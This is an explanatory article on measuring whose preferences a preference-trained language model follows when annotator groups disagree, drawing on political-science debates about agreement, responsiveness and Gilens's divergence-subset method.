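# Measuring whose preferences a fine-tuned language model follows when annotator groups disagree

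## What it means for a model to follow one group rather than another

Companies that build chatbots from large language models use human judgments to teach the models which kinds of response to give. The people who supply these judgments, called annotators, often disagree. On political, moral and cultural questions, their views can differ by age, gender, race, party or country, so a model that answers such questions will be closer to some annotators' views than to others'. Political scientists faced a similar problem when they asked whether government policy follows the wishes of the rich or of everyone else. It is easy to count how often outcomes match a group's wishes, but an outcome can match those wishes without having been influenced by them.

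In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether a town should allow facial-recognition cameras at its street festival. One candidate response sets out the arguments without recommending anything, and the other recommends against the cameras on privacy grounds. A hundred raters compare the two. Twenty-eight of the 40 raters under 35 prefer the response with the recommendation, but only 18 of the 60 raters over 55 do. An annotator group is a set of raters who share a recorded attribute, here an age band. A contested item is one on which the groups under study give different judgments, as these two groups do on the camera question.

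### How preference training uses the judgments

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce the kinds of responses that people, or a model of people, rated higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. When several raters judge the same output, developers also have to combine their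 judgments, for instance by majority rule, a step that Coyne (2026) lists in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

A model may resemble a group of raters because of the text it learned from or the principles its developer chose, and not because of anything the raters did. Preference training comes after pretraining on huge amounts of text, and is used alongside other methods that Lambert describes, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and also describes a training process aimed at the values in a constitution that Anthropic publishes.

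Training sets usually omit the identities of the raters who made the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write each record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, with no field for the rater. In this format, the camera question would produce 54 records in favor of the neutral response and 46 in favor of the recommendation. A pool in which 18 of the 40 younger raters and 28 of the 60 older ones preferred the recommendation would produce the same counts with almost no age divide, so the training data can't distinguish the two pools. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that the standard method largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile conflicting preferences.

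Some pipelines discard even the 54–46 split. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take the majority vote on each pair before fitting a model, which makes a narrow majority look the same as a unanimous one. When a pipeline does keep the split, it appears as a smaller gap between the two responses' scores, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). A small gap could also mean that everyone found the responses about equally good.

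Outsiders rarely learn who the raters were. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's 2023 Gemini report mentions diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data initiatives, but doesn't make clear whether these included preference data. Anthropic's passage on crowd workers covers their pay and working conditions but not their ages, countries or politics. Research datasets can be much more informative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one with 3,603 annotators living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who gave a median of 67 comparisons each. Their instructions told them to go by their own opinion, not an external rubric. This matters because, as Coyne points out, raters are sometimes used to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, and disagreement among such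 raters may only show that they read the designers' policy differently.

### Agreement, responsiveness and influence

If the trained model gives the neutral response to the camera question, it agrees with the majority of the older raters. Agreement means how close a model's outputs are to a group's judgments, whatever the cause; political scientists often call this congruence. A single item can't show more than agreement, because the model might avoid recommendations on every subject and would then have avoided one here even if every older rater had asked for a recommendation.

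Responsiveness is a matter of many items. Collect a few hundred prompts, each with one response that takes a side and one that does not, and fit a line:

outcome = a + b × support + error

The outcome is 1 when the model takes a side and 0 when it stays neutral. Support is the share of a group's raters who prefer the response that takes a side. The number a is how often the model takes a side on items where nobody in the group wants it to. The slope b, which is the model's responsiveness to the group, is how much that frequency rises as the group's support goes from none to all. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the model would take a side 10 percent of the time at zero support and 60 percent at full support. The error term covers everything the group's support does not account for.

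A group's influence is the change in the outcome that a change in its judgments would cause. Measuring the older raters' influence would require changing their judgments, keeping everything else fixed, retraining the model and observing what it does. The slope b does not measure this effect. Suppose a developer used only the younger raters' comparisons, in a population where old and young agree on most things. A regression on the older raters' support would still give a positive b, even though their ratings never entered the training data. Their agreement with the model is coincidental, because it arises from the views they share with the younger raters, who do have influence.

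Agreement can mislead even when nobody has influence. Suppose that two groups each have views on 16 government policies, of which four pass.

| | Favored policies that passed | Opposed policies that passed | Matches with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 passed + 7 blocked = 10 of 16 |
| Group B | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 1 passed + 9 blocked = 10 of 16 |

The two groups get their way equally often, but only group A's support makes a difference. A policy that group A favors is three times as likely to pass as one it opposes, while a quarter of policies pass whether group B favors or opposes them. In the equation, with support counted as yes or no, group A has a = 1/8 and b = 1/4, and group B has a = 1/4 and b = 0. Group B does well because it opposes most proposals and most proposals fail. If one in four policies were chosen at random to pass, group B would still expect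 10 matches out of 16, while group A would expect only 8.

In a similar example with model outputs instead of policies, the model takes a side on four of 16 prompts. The younger raters want it to take a side on eight prompts, and it does so on three of those and one of the other eight. The older raters want it to take a side on only four prompts, and it does so on one of those and three of the 12 where they don't want it to. Each group agrees with the model on 10 prompts, but only the younger raters' wishes help predict when the model will take a side.

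Responsiveness is harder to apply to pairs of responses than to policy proposals, because a pair often has no equivalent of the status quo to serve as a natural "no". A dataset may label the two responses 1 and 2 in arbitrary order. The slope then reduces, on average, to twice the agreement rate minus one, which is 0.25 for both groups in this example, so the difference between their slopes disappears. Responsiveness adds information beyond agreement only if "yes" means the same thing on every item, such as taking a side, refusing to answer or leaning left.

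Something close to group B's position has occurred with real models. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss federal referenda to nine language models and compared their votes with the actual results. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48, at nearly the same rate whether a Yes would have been the progressive choice (91 percent No) or the conservative one (94 percent). It still matched the electorate on 29 votes (60.4 percent). These figures imply that always voting No would have matched the electorate on between 26 and 32 votes, so Grok's match rate is no evidence that it tracked Swiss opinion. GPT-5.4 matched 97.9 percent of the results, which no fixed answer could do. However, the queries gave each vote's title and date, so the model might have recalled the published results.

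A government can also be responsive without agreeing with its citizens. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, imagines two governments that both start with a minimum wage of $11. In one place, the wage citizens want rises from $10 to $11 and the government does nothing, so the minimum wage is now exactly what they want. In the other, the wage citizens want rises from $8 to $9 and the government raises the minimum to $12, which is perfectly responsive but still $3 above what they want. Matsusaka also compared 4,192 votes by American state legislators on 33 laws with the results of later referendums on those laws in the legislators' districts. The votes matched the district's majority 66 percent of the time, and the slope was 1.08. But across 66 separate estimates, one for each law and chamber, higher slopes were not associated with more matches.

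Matsusaka concludes that researchers should not use responsiveness as a stand-in for congruence. That seems right for studying whether representatives share their constituents' views. It is less useful for determining whom a model follows, because a model that follows no group will still produce outputs that match some group's views. The slope, which measures responsiveness, at least shows whether the outputs change with a group's views.

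Both measures also assume that ratings reflect real opinions and that raters understand the question in the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding a real opinion, or interpret a word like "helpful" differently. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Groups can therefore appear to disagree about an item even when their values do not differ.

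### What counts as the model's outcome

So far the outcome has been a chosen response, coded 1 or 0. This is the simplest kind of outcome, but models do not always choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of Barmettler's referendum questions in the main condition, so the analysis of votes had to leave it out. A rating on a scale carries more information. In a second test, Barmettler gave models a Swiss voter questionnaire with four possible answers, scored 0 (No), 25, 75 and 100 (Yes). The eight main models agreed most with left parties on the questionnaire, but most of them agreed most with the center on the referenda, where agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower. Barmettler warns that some of this difference comes from the change of scale rather than from politics.

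A third kind of outcome is the score a reward model gives. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) paired each survey question with each of its possible answers and had seven public reward models score every pair, which avoids refusals. To compare the scores with people's answers, Elle converted them into a distribution by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Doubling all three scores keeps the ranking the same but raises the first answer to about 87 percent, so a reward model can move nearer to or further from a group just because its scores are more spread out. Reward scores also come earlier in the pipeline than anything a user sees, and Halpern and colleagues caution that strong optimization can turn a small gap in score into a large shift in what the language model produces.

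Asking the language model the same question many times also produces a distribution of answers. Agreement is then the distance between the model's percentages and the raters'. A model that recommended against the cameras 46 percent of the time would match the raters' overall split. It would be closer to the older raters (30 percent, 16 points away) than to the younger ones (70 percent, 24 points away) simply because the pool contained more older people.

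### Why consensus items cannot settle the matter

Whichever outcome a researcher picks, most of a model's agreement with a group may come from items on which the groups themselves agreed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) scored models on how often they voted with Democratic and with Republican members of Congress. Because many bills pass with majorities from both parties, a model can score well with both.

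Suppose young and old raters give the same judgments on 80 of 100 items, and the model matches them on 76 of those. On the 20 contested items, it sides with the young 18 times and the old twice. Its agreement is therefore 94 percent with the young and 78 percent with the old, but 76 of its matches with each group are on items where the groups agree, so we can't tell from them which group it follows. A regression on the 80 shared items doesn't help, because the two groups' support is identical on those items and gives the same slope. The results on those items would be the same if the model had learned from the young alone, the old alone, or a developer's staff who happened to agree with both.

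## How political scientists tested whether policy follows the rich

Income groups in the United States agree about most policies, which makes it hard to tell which group the government follows. The 80 shared items pose the same problem. In *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness* (2005), Martin Gilens, a political scientist at Princeton University, dealt with it by comparing the groups only on policies where their support differed. Several later studies copied this design, and others disputed what it shows.

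### From survey questions to slopes

Gilens started with 1,935 questions from national surveys of Americans between 1981 and 2002, and analyzed 1,781 of them. For each question, respondents said whether they favored or opposed a specific change in federal policy, such as raising the minimum wage or sending troops to Bosnia.

The surveys used different income brackets, so the lowest bracket might hold a tenth of the population in one survey and a quarter in another. To make them comparable, Gilens placed each bracket at the midpoint of the percentiles it covered. A bracket holding the poorest 20 percent of respondents would be placed at the 10th percentile, and one covering the 20th to the 50th would be placed at the 35th. For each question, he then fitted a regression that predicted support from the income percentile and its square. The squared term lets the curve bend, so it can fit policies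 that people in the middle like more, or less, than both the rich and the poor do. He used the curve's values at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles to estimate support among the poor, the middle and the rich. The "rich" in this measure are not especially rich, since Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), put the 90th percentile at about $146,000 of household income in 2012 dollars.

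Gilens and a team of research assistants then searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether each proposed change took place within four years of the survey. They coded the outcome as 1 ("yes") if it did and 0 ("no") if the status quo remained.

The last step was a separate logistic regression for each income group:

log odds of adoption = a + b × support

The odds are the chance that a policy passes divided by the chance that it fails. Modeling the logarithm of the odds keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 100 percent, whereas a straight line fitted to the chance itself can go outside that range. The slope b still measures responsiveness. With support running from 0 to 1, a slope of 2.25 means that the odds of a policy passing are about 9.5 times as high when everyone in the group favors it as when nobody does.

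Across all the questions, the slope was 1.22 for the poor, 1.63 for the middle and 2.25 for the rich. Taken alone, the slopes suggest that government responds to all three groups, but more to those with more money. However, support for a policy tends to rise and fall together across income groups, so some or all of the slope for the poor could arise because they happen to agree with richer people.

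Gilens therefore refitted the regressions on divergence subsets, which contain only the questions on which two groups' support differed by more than a set amount. The subset for the poor and the rich had 887 questions, and the subset for the middle and the rich had 498.

| Questions | Group | Slope | Chance of adoption at 10% support | Chance of adoption at 90% support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,781 | Poor | 1.22 | 23% | 45% |
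| | Middle | 1.63 | 21% | 49% |
| | Rich | 2.25 | 17% | 55% |
| 887 on which poor and rich differ | Poor | 0.04 | 33% | 34% |
| | Rich | 1.92 | 19% | 52% |
| 498 on which middle and rich differ | Middle | 0.33 | 30% | 36% |
| | Rich | 1.80 | 20% | 51% |

The last two columns convert the slopes into probabilities, assuming that a proposal with 50 percent support has a one-in-three chance of passing, since about a third of the proposals in Gilens's data passed. A different starting point would move all the percentages up or down, but the contrast between rich and poor would remain. On the questions that divide the two groups, a policy that nearly all poor people want is no more likely to pass than one that hardly any of them want, while the slope for the rich is only slightly smaller.

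Gilens concluded that when income groups want different policies, outcomes bear virtually no relationship to what poor or middle-income Americans prefer. In his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he wrote that under most circumstances, the preferences of the vast majority appear to have "essentially no impact" on which policies the government adopts.

The book's slopes look much smaller because it also measures support in log odds. For the rich, Gilens's slides *Affluence & Influence* (2024) give a slope of 0.53 instead of 2.25, but the two formulas predict nearly the same effect. Under the same one-in-three assumption, raising support from 20 to 80 percent raises the chance of adoption from 19 to 51 percent with the log-odds formula and from 20 to 50 percent with the earlier one. Slopes from two studies can't be compared without checking what scale each study uses for support.

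A question can enter a divergence subset even if both groups' majorities are on the same side. If 85 percent of rich people and 65 percent of middle-income people favor a policy, the gap is 20 points, but both majorities want it to pass. Gilens kept such cases on purpose. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (The Monkey Cage, 2012), he argued that differences of degree can matter as much as differences between majorities, or more, because strongly supported policies are considerably more likely to pass than weakly supported ones.

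### Putting the groups in one regression

Instead of dropping questions, researchers can separate two groups whose views overlap by entering both groups' support in the same regression. Each slope then describes how the outcome changes when one group's support changes and the other's stays fixed. Gilens and Page did this with 1,779 proposals, using the middle as a proxy for average citizens and the rich as a proxy for economic elites. They added a score for organized interest groups, which rises with the number of powerful groups in favor of a proposal and falls with the number against. The score uses logarithms because they expected each additional group to matter less than the one before.

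With each group in its own regression, the slopes were 0.64 for average citizens and 0.81 for elites. (Gilens and Page rescaled all their predictors, so these numbers aren't comparable to the ones above either.) In the joint regression, the slope for average citizens fell to 0.03, while the slopes for elites and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. When the other two groups are neutral, the predicted chance that a proposal passes is 18 percent if a fifth of elites favor it and 45 percent if four-fifths do. The same calculation for average citizens gives around 30 percent however many of them are in favor.

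Gilens and Page wrote that average citizens often get what they want because they often want what the rich want. They called this "democracy by coincidence". They also wrote that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally loses. Their regression slopes don't establish that claim about who wins. The regression's three predictors together also account for only 7.4 percent of the variation in outcomes, and support among the middle and the rich is so highly correlated (0.94 before Gilens and Page adjusted for measurement error, 0.78 after) that their separate slopes are hard to estimate reliably.

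### Counting wins when majorities disagree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), directly tested the claim about losing. From the same 1,779 proposals, they kept only those on which majorities of the rich and the middle disagreed, a stricter filter than Gilens's. The majorities agreed on 1,594 proposals, or 89.6 percent, leaving 185. Even on those, the two groups' support differed by only 10.9 points on average.

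A group wins if it favors a proposal that passes or opposes one that fails.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in favor, middle against (107) | 40 (rich win) | 67 (middle wins) |
| Middle in favor, rich against (78) | 20 (middle wins) | 58 (rich win) |

The rich won 98 times (53 percent) and the middle won 87 times (47 percent), a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The result barely changed among the 101 proposals with a gap of at least ten points, where the rich won 56 times and the middle won 45. Branham and colleagues concluded that the rich do not dominate.

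But a coin flip is the wrong benchmark here, for the same reason that group B looked successful in the earlier example. The middle opposed more of the 185 proposals than the rich did, and only 60 passed. If those 60 had been picked at random, the middle would have won about 98 times on average and the rich about 87. In fact, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87. Comparing the rich's 53 percent win share with 50 percent therefore understates how much better they did than chance.

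Branham and colleagues partly address this by comparing adoption rates. Proposals that only the rich favored passed 37 percent of the time, and those that only the middle favored passed 26 percent of the time. They report p = 0.05 for the difference, though an ordinary two-sided test on their counts gives about 0.09. The rich had a visible advantage, but it was measured on few cases and falls far short of showing that the middle had no influence.

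The regressions seem to have shown so much more inequality than the counts mostly because they included the 1,594 proposals on which the two groups' majorities agreed, which the counts leave out. When both majorities were in favor, the proposal passed 44 percent of the time if the rich were keener than the middle and 35 percent if the middle was keener. When both were against, it passed 28 percent of the time if the middle was more opposed and 17 percent if the rich were. When Branham and colleagues ran Gilens and Page's regression on these proposals alone, they got similar results to the full sample. On the 185 disputed proposals, they couldn't tell whether either group's support made any difference. That isn't strong evidence of equality, because the sample is small and both groups' support tends to be near 50 percent. It does show that Gilens and Page's result is mostly about intensity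 of support, and that their regression didn't justify their sentence about majorities losing.

The poor do worse, as proposals that only they favored passed 18.6 percent of the time. That is below the 23.8 percent for proposals that none of the three groups favored, although the difference could be chance. Proposals that the poor and the middle favored and the rich opposed passed 20.4 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those that the rich and the middle favored and the poor opposed. Yet these differences hardly show up in the win share. Branham and colleagues' counts imply that the rich and the poor had opposing majorities on 312 proposals and that the rich won 168 of them, or 54 percent. If proposals had passed at random at the same overall rate, the rich would have won about 46 percent.

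The policies the rich won were also ideologically mixed. Of those adopted over the middle class's objections, 15 were conservative and eight were liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. A researcher who took conservative outcomes as a sign that the rich were in charge would have misclassified a good part of the record. The same caution applies to using a model's left or right lean as evidence of which raters it follows.

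### The 2015 dispute over coincidental agreement

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, raised a different objection in 2015. Everyone accepted that two groups get the same policies when they want the same things, but Enns argued that they can also get the same policies when their levels of support differ widely.

Suppose that 72 percent of middle-income people want more school funding and 52 percent want a higher minimum wage, while among the rich 60 percent want the first and 40 percent the second. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, so both would enter a divergence subset. But if the government has the money or time for only one, it will choose school funding whichever group it listens to, because both groups rank school funding first. On this view, the relevant measure is relative support, which is how popular a policy is with a group compared with other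 policies.

In Gilens's data, the middle and the rich often ranked proposals similarly. Even among proposals where their support differed by more than ten points, the correlation between the two groups' support was 0.68. As a thought experiment, Enns applied the slope that Gilens had estimated for the rich to the middle's support for those proposals, then compared the predicted chances of adoption with those for the rich. The two sets of predictions followed almost the same curve when plotted against the support of the rich. About two-thirds of the predictions for the middle also fell inside the 95 percent confidence intervals around those for the rich, but this is weaker evidence because imprecise estimates have wide intervals that are easy to fall inside.

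Strong Democrats and strong Republicans agreed much less often than income groups did. In surveys from 1999 to 2002, the correlation between the two parties' support for proposals was only 0.43, and it was 0.21 on proposals where they differed by at least ten points. When Enns repeated the thought experiment with these groups, 76 percent of the predictions fell outside the intervals. The amount of coincidental agreement depends on which groups a researcher compares, and in a study of annotators, parties will probably be easier to separate than income bands.

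In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens replied that Enns had answered a different question. He pointed out that he had always distinguished a group's influence over policy from the match between policy and its preferences, and had said himself that the groups' preferences often line up. On his account, the middle benefits from victories it did not cause, an arrangement he called a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy" (quoted in Elkjær and Klitgaard's *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, 2021). He also denied that the match was good enough to keep the middle satisfied, since the rich were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favored adopted. Finally, he objected to the thought experiment, including the shape of its curve and how Enns calculated the confidence intervals.

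In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns replied that he had claimed only that the middle should be about as satisfied as the rich, though neither might be very satisfied. The "twice as likely" figure came from 5.1 percent of the data. Giving the middle the same success rate as the rich on those proposals would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of the total. Enns had taken the shape of the curve from Gilens's own work, and the two sets of predictions stayed close even without the confidence intervals.

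Enns added the example of voters and nonvoters, who rank five redistributive policies in the same order, with the minimum wage first and easier union organizing last. Support for each policy is 8 to 14 points higher among nonvoters, which might suggest that higher turnout would bring more redistribution. But since both groups rank union organizing last, it isn't obvious that a government following nonvoters would do anything different about unions.

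The figure of 20 outcomes is less reassuring than Enns made it sound. If 20 proposals are 1.1 percent of the data, then 5.1 percent is about 93 proposals, so more than a fifth of the outcomes in that subset would have changed. Dividing by all the proposals is reasonable for estimating how different American policy would look, but working out whom the government follows requires dividing by only the proposals on which the groups differ. For that purpose, Gilens's distinction between influence and agreement holds up.

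The exchange left a puzzle, however. If policy followed only the rich, and the middle's support still had a correlation of 0.68 with theirs on the divided proposals, that correlation alone should have given the middle a slope roughly two-thirds as steep as the rich's. Gilens estimated slopes of 0.33 for the middle and 1.80 for the rich, so the middle's was less than a fifth as steep. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, later examined the subsetting step.

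### Europe and the wider literature

Researchers in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden built versions of Gilens's dataset for their own countries. In *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues (2023) pooled the four datasets, which gave them 1,958 survey questions, and checked whether each proposed change happened within two years. They used linear regressions, so their slopes represent changes in probability. With all the questions included, the slope for the middle was about half the slope for the rich, and the slope for the poor was about a quarter of it.

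On the questions where the poor and the rich differed by at least ten points, the slopes were −0.061 for the poor and 0.563 for the rich. A policy that all of the rich wanted was about 56 percentage points more likely to pass than one that none of them wanted, while support among the poor made no detectable difference. Where the middle and the rich differed, the slopes were −0.090 and 0.539. This is very close to Gilens's pattern, but it depends on the same subsetting step and shares any flaws in that step.

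Mathisen and colleagues also used all the questions to predict adoption from the gap between two groups' support, holding the middle's support constant. The chance of adoption rose by about nine points for every ten points by which support among the rich exceeded support among the middle. This is stronger evidence that policy favors the rich than the other approach provides, because it doesn't rely on a subset of questions on which the groups disagreed.

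The similarity to the United States is surprising, because these countries have less inequality, stronger unions and cheaper election campaigns. Left-wing parties in government reduced the tilt toward the rich in three of the four countries, but in Norway the tilt appeared only when the left was in power. That reversal disappeared when Mathisen and colleagues looked only at economic and welfare policy.

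Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed the field, collecting 1,163 estimates of policy responsiveness from 25 studies. Of the estimates comparing rich and poor, about two thirds showed policy responding more to the rich, 12 percent showed it responding more to the poor, 5 percent showed roughly equal responsiveness, and 18 percent were ambiguous. Of those comparing the rich with the middle-income group, about 60 percent showed policy responding more to the rich and 10 percent showed it responding more to the middle.

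The most common result in the comparisons of rich and poor was also the most extreme, with a positive slope for the rich and a negative one for the poor. How often it appears depends heavily on how researchers set up the regression. After adjusting for other features of the studies, Elkjær and Klitgaard estimated its probability at 0.08 when each income group has its own regression and 0.59 when the groups share one. Studies limited to questions on which preferences diverge also tended to find larger differences between groups. Policy area made no significant difference. The extreme result was more common outside the United States (about seven comparisons in ten) than inside it (three in ten).

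A joint regression might give starker results because it removes coincidental agreement, as Gilens and Page intended, or because regression estimates become unreliable when the predictors are nearly identical. Elkjær and Klitgaard tested these explanations by comparing regions. They reasoned that if joint regressions were detecting real differences in influence, the choice of regression should matter less in Europe, where research on the welfare state suggests poorer people have more political power. It mattered just as much there, which they took as a sign of a statistical problem. But their premise about Europe is doubtful. Mathisen and colleagues suggest that Europe's generous welfare states may be the legacy of an earlier period, when left-wing governments did respond to poorer citizens on economic policy. In their own data, they found no such difference between left-wing and right-wing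 governments after 1998.

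## Why keeping only the disagreements can mislead

Gilens found that, on policies that divided the middle class from the rich, the slope for the middle class was much shallower than coincidental agreement alone should have produced. Enns traced this puzzling result to keeping only the policies on which the groups differed, which had seemed the safest step. A study of annotators can go wrong in the same way, as a little algebra shows.

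### What one group's slope measures

Suppose the chance that a policy passes depends on its support among the poor, P, and among the rich, R:

outcome = a + bP × P + bR × R + error

The weight bP is the effect of raising the poor's support while the rich's stays the same, and bR is the reverse. A researcher who studies the poor alone fits a line with only P in it. The slope of that line is the covariance of the outcome and P (how much they move together) divided by the variance of P (how much P moves). Substituting the equation above for the outcome gives

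slope on P = bP + bR × Cov(P, R) / Var(P)

as long as the error has nothing to do with P. The fraction at the end is the number of points by which the rich's support rises, on average, when the poor's rises by one. So the poor's slope contains their own weight plus a share of the rich's. If the fraction is 0.8 and the government listens only to the rich, the poor still get a slope of 0.8 × bR, all of it coincidental agreement.

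Gilens selected contested policies to shrink this fraction. But the selection can make the fraction negative, which puts the poor's slope below their true weight. A reader's comment on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), illustrates this with four policies.

| Policy | Poor in favor | Rich in favor | Chance of passing if each group has a weight of one half | Chance of passing if only the rich matter |
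|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A divergence subset would include only policies 2 and 3. If the groups have equal weight, both policies have a 50 percent chance of passing, so the slope is zero for both groups, even though together they determine everything the government does. If only the rich matter, the slopes are −1 for the poor and +1 for the rich. A researcher might conclude that the government does the opposite of what poor people want, when it actually ignores what they want.

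On these two policies the groups are exactly opposed (R is always 100 − P), so the fraction in the formula is −1. The poor's slope is then bP − bR and the rich's is bR − bP. We can estimate only the difference between the weights from this subset, so two slopes of zero could mean that both groups matter equally or that neither matters. Putting both groups in one regression doesn't help, because P determines R.

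A joint regression on all four policies does work. From policy 1 to policy 4, both groups' support rises by 60 points and so does the chance of passing, so the two groups' weights add up to 1. Policies 2 and 3 give the poor's weight minus the rich's, which is 0 in one scenario and −1 in the other. The weights are therefore one half each in the first scenario, and 0 for the poor and 1 for the rich in the second. Policies on which the groups agree can't by themselves show whom the government follows, but they supply the sum of the weights, which the contested policies can't.

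A researcher can easily create exact opposition in rating data by recording only which response each group's majority chose and keeping only the pairs on which the majorities disagree. The groups are then exactly opposed on every remaining pair, so the win share depends only on the difference between their weights. We would therefore expect a win share of 50 percent both from a model that weighs the two groups equally and from a model that ignores them.

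### How Simpson's paradox arises in Gilens's data

Income groups are far from exactly opposed. Support among the poor and support among the rich have a correlation of 0.84 across all of Gilens's proposals, and the correlation is still 0.60 on the 723 proposals in his book's data where the two differ by more than ten points. A correlation of 0.60 makes the fraction positive, so the poor should have had a clearly positive slope even if the government ignored their preferences. The slope in Gilens's book was 0.02, so something other than the two groups' support must have lowered it.

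Enns found that at any given level of support, a proposal was more likely to pass if the rich liked it more than the poor did. This difference in base rates would matter little if both kinds of proposal were spread evenly across levels of support, but the ten-point rule prevents that. A proposal that the rich favor by more than ten points over the poor can't have 90 percent support among the poor or 10 percent support among the rich. For proposals that the poor like more, the limits are reversed. Gilens's subset also contains more proposals that the rich prefer. As a result, the proposals with better odds tend to have lower support among the poor and higher support among the rich.

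This can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset weakens, disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Here is an invented example.

| | Poor in favor | Rich in favor | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the rich like more | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Proposals the poor like more | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| | 80% | 50% | 35% |

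In each half of the table, the chance of passing rises by 15 points when the poor's support rises by 30. When the halves are combined, the relationship disappears, and proposals pass 35 percent of the time on average whether the poor's support is 20, 50 or 80 percent. When Enns split Gilens's data in the same way, the chance of passing rose with the poor's support at similar rates in both halves, but the line for the combined data was flat.

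### Three tests of the explanation

Enns first tested whether Gilens's method would detect equal responsiveness to the poor and the rich if it existed. Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which the two groups' support had the same averages, ranges and covariance as in the real data. Each simulated proposal's chance of passing depended on both groups' support, with a true slope of 0.164 for each. A yes-or-no variable, the group intercept, also raised the chance whenever the rich liked the proposal more than the poor did. Applied to these datasets, Gilens's method gave median slopes of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, so it missed the poor's influence and made the rich's look three times its true size. Gilens had found almost the same slopes, 0.02 and 0.46, in the real data.

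This result depends on the group intercept. Without it, the formula predicts a slope of about 0.26 for both groups (0.164 plus 0.60 × 0.164), assuming their support varies by similar amounts. So the simulation shows only that selecting contested items can hide an influential group when the items one group prefers also have better odds for some other reason. Enns included the intercept because the real data have one, and took its size from those data.

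The second test used matching on the real data. Enns sorted the 723 proposals into bands by level of support. Within each band, Enns paired proposals that the rich liked more with proposals that the poor liked more and dropped any that had no partner, so that both kinds had the same spread of support. Because Enns dropped surplus proposals at random, the matching was repeated 1,000 times. Between 430 and 460 proposals remained, and the correlation between the two groups' support stayed at about 0.59. If Gilens's flat slope for the poor had been genuine, it should have stayed flat after matching.

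For the third test, Enns kept all 723 proposals and added the group intercept to Gilens's regressions. The intercept absorbs the difference in base rates, so the slope reflects only the relationship within each kind of proposal. The full results are in Enns's online supplement.

| Slope for | Gilens's method | After matching | With a group intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (compared with rich) | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
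| Rich (compared with poor) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Middle (compared with rich) | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Rich (compared with middle) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

With either correction, the slopes are no longer near zero, although the slope of 0.25 for the middle could still be due to chance (p = 0.14). The corrected slopes don't show that policy follows the poor more than the rich. The matched slopes, 0.44 for the poor (95 percent range 0.24 to 0.64) and 0.31 for the rich (0.14 to 0.45), come from different sets of proposals, and their ranges overlap.

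The same problem affected research on men and women. Using Gilens's data, Kopkin and Roberts (2023) looked at 538 proposals on which men and women differed by at least eight points, and found essentially no response to women's preferences. Mathisen (2024) used a longer version of the data and a ten-point cutoff, and found that policies were less likely to pass the more women wanted them. When Enns added a group intercept, the slope for women rose from 0.02 to 0.52 in the first study and from −0.22 to 0.38 in the second. The two studies measured support on different scales, so their slopes can't be compared. Matching gave slopes of 0.68 for the first study and 0.21 for the second, but the second estimate used only 138 proposals and has a 95 percent range of −0.26 to 0.72.

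The slopes for men changed much less, which Enns explains by the distributions of support. In Mathisen's data, support among women reached 93.7 percent on the proposals that women liked more, but only 70.6 percent on those that men liked more. Support among men reached about 82 percent on both kinds. The proposals that men liked more, which had better odds, were therefore bunched at the low end of the women's scale, while the two kinds mostly overlapped on the men's scale.

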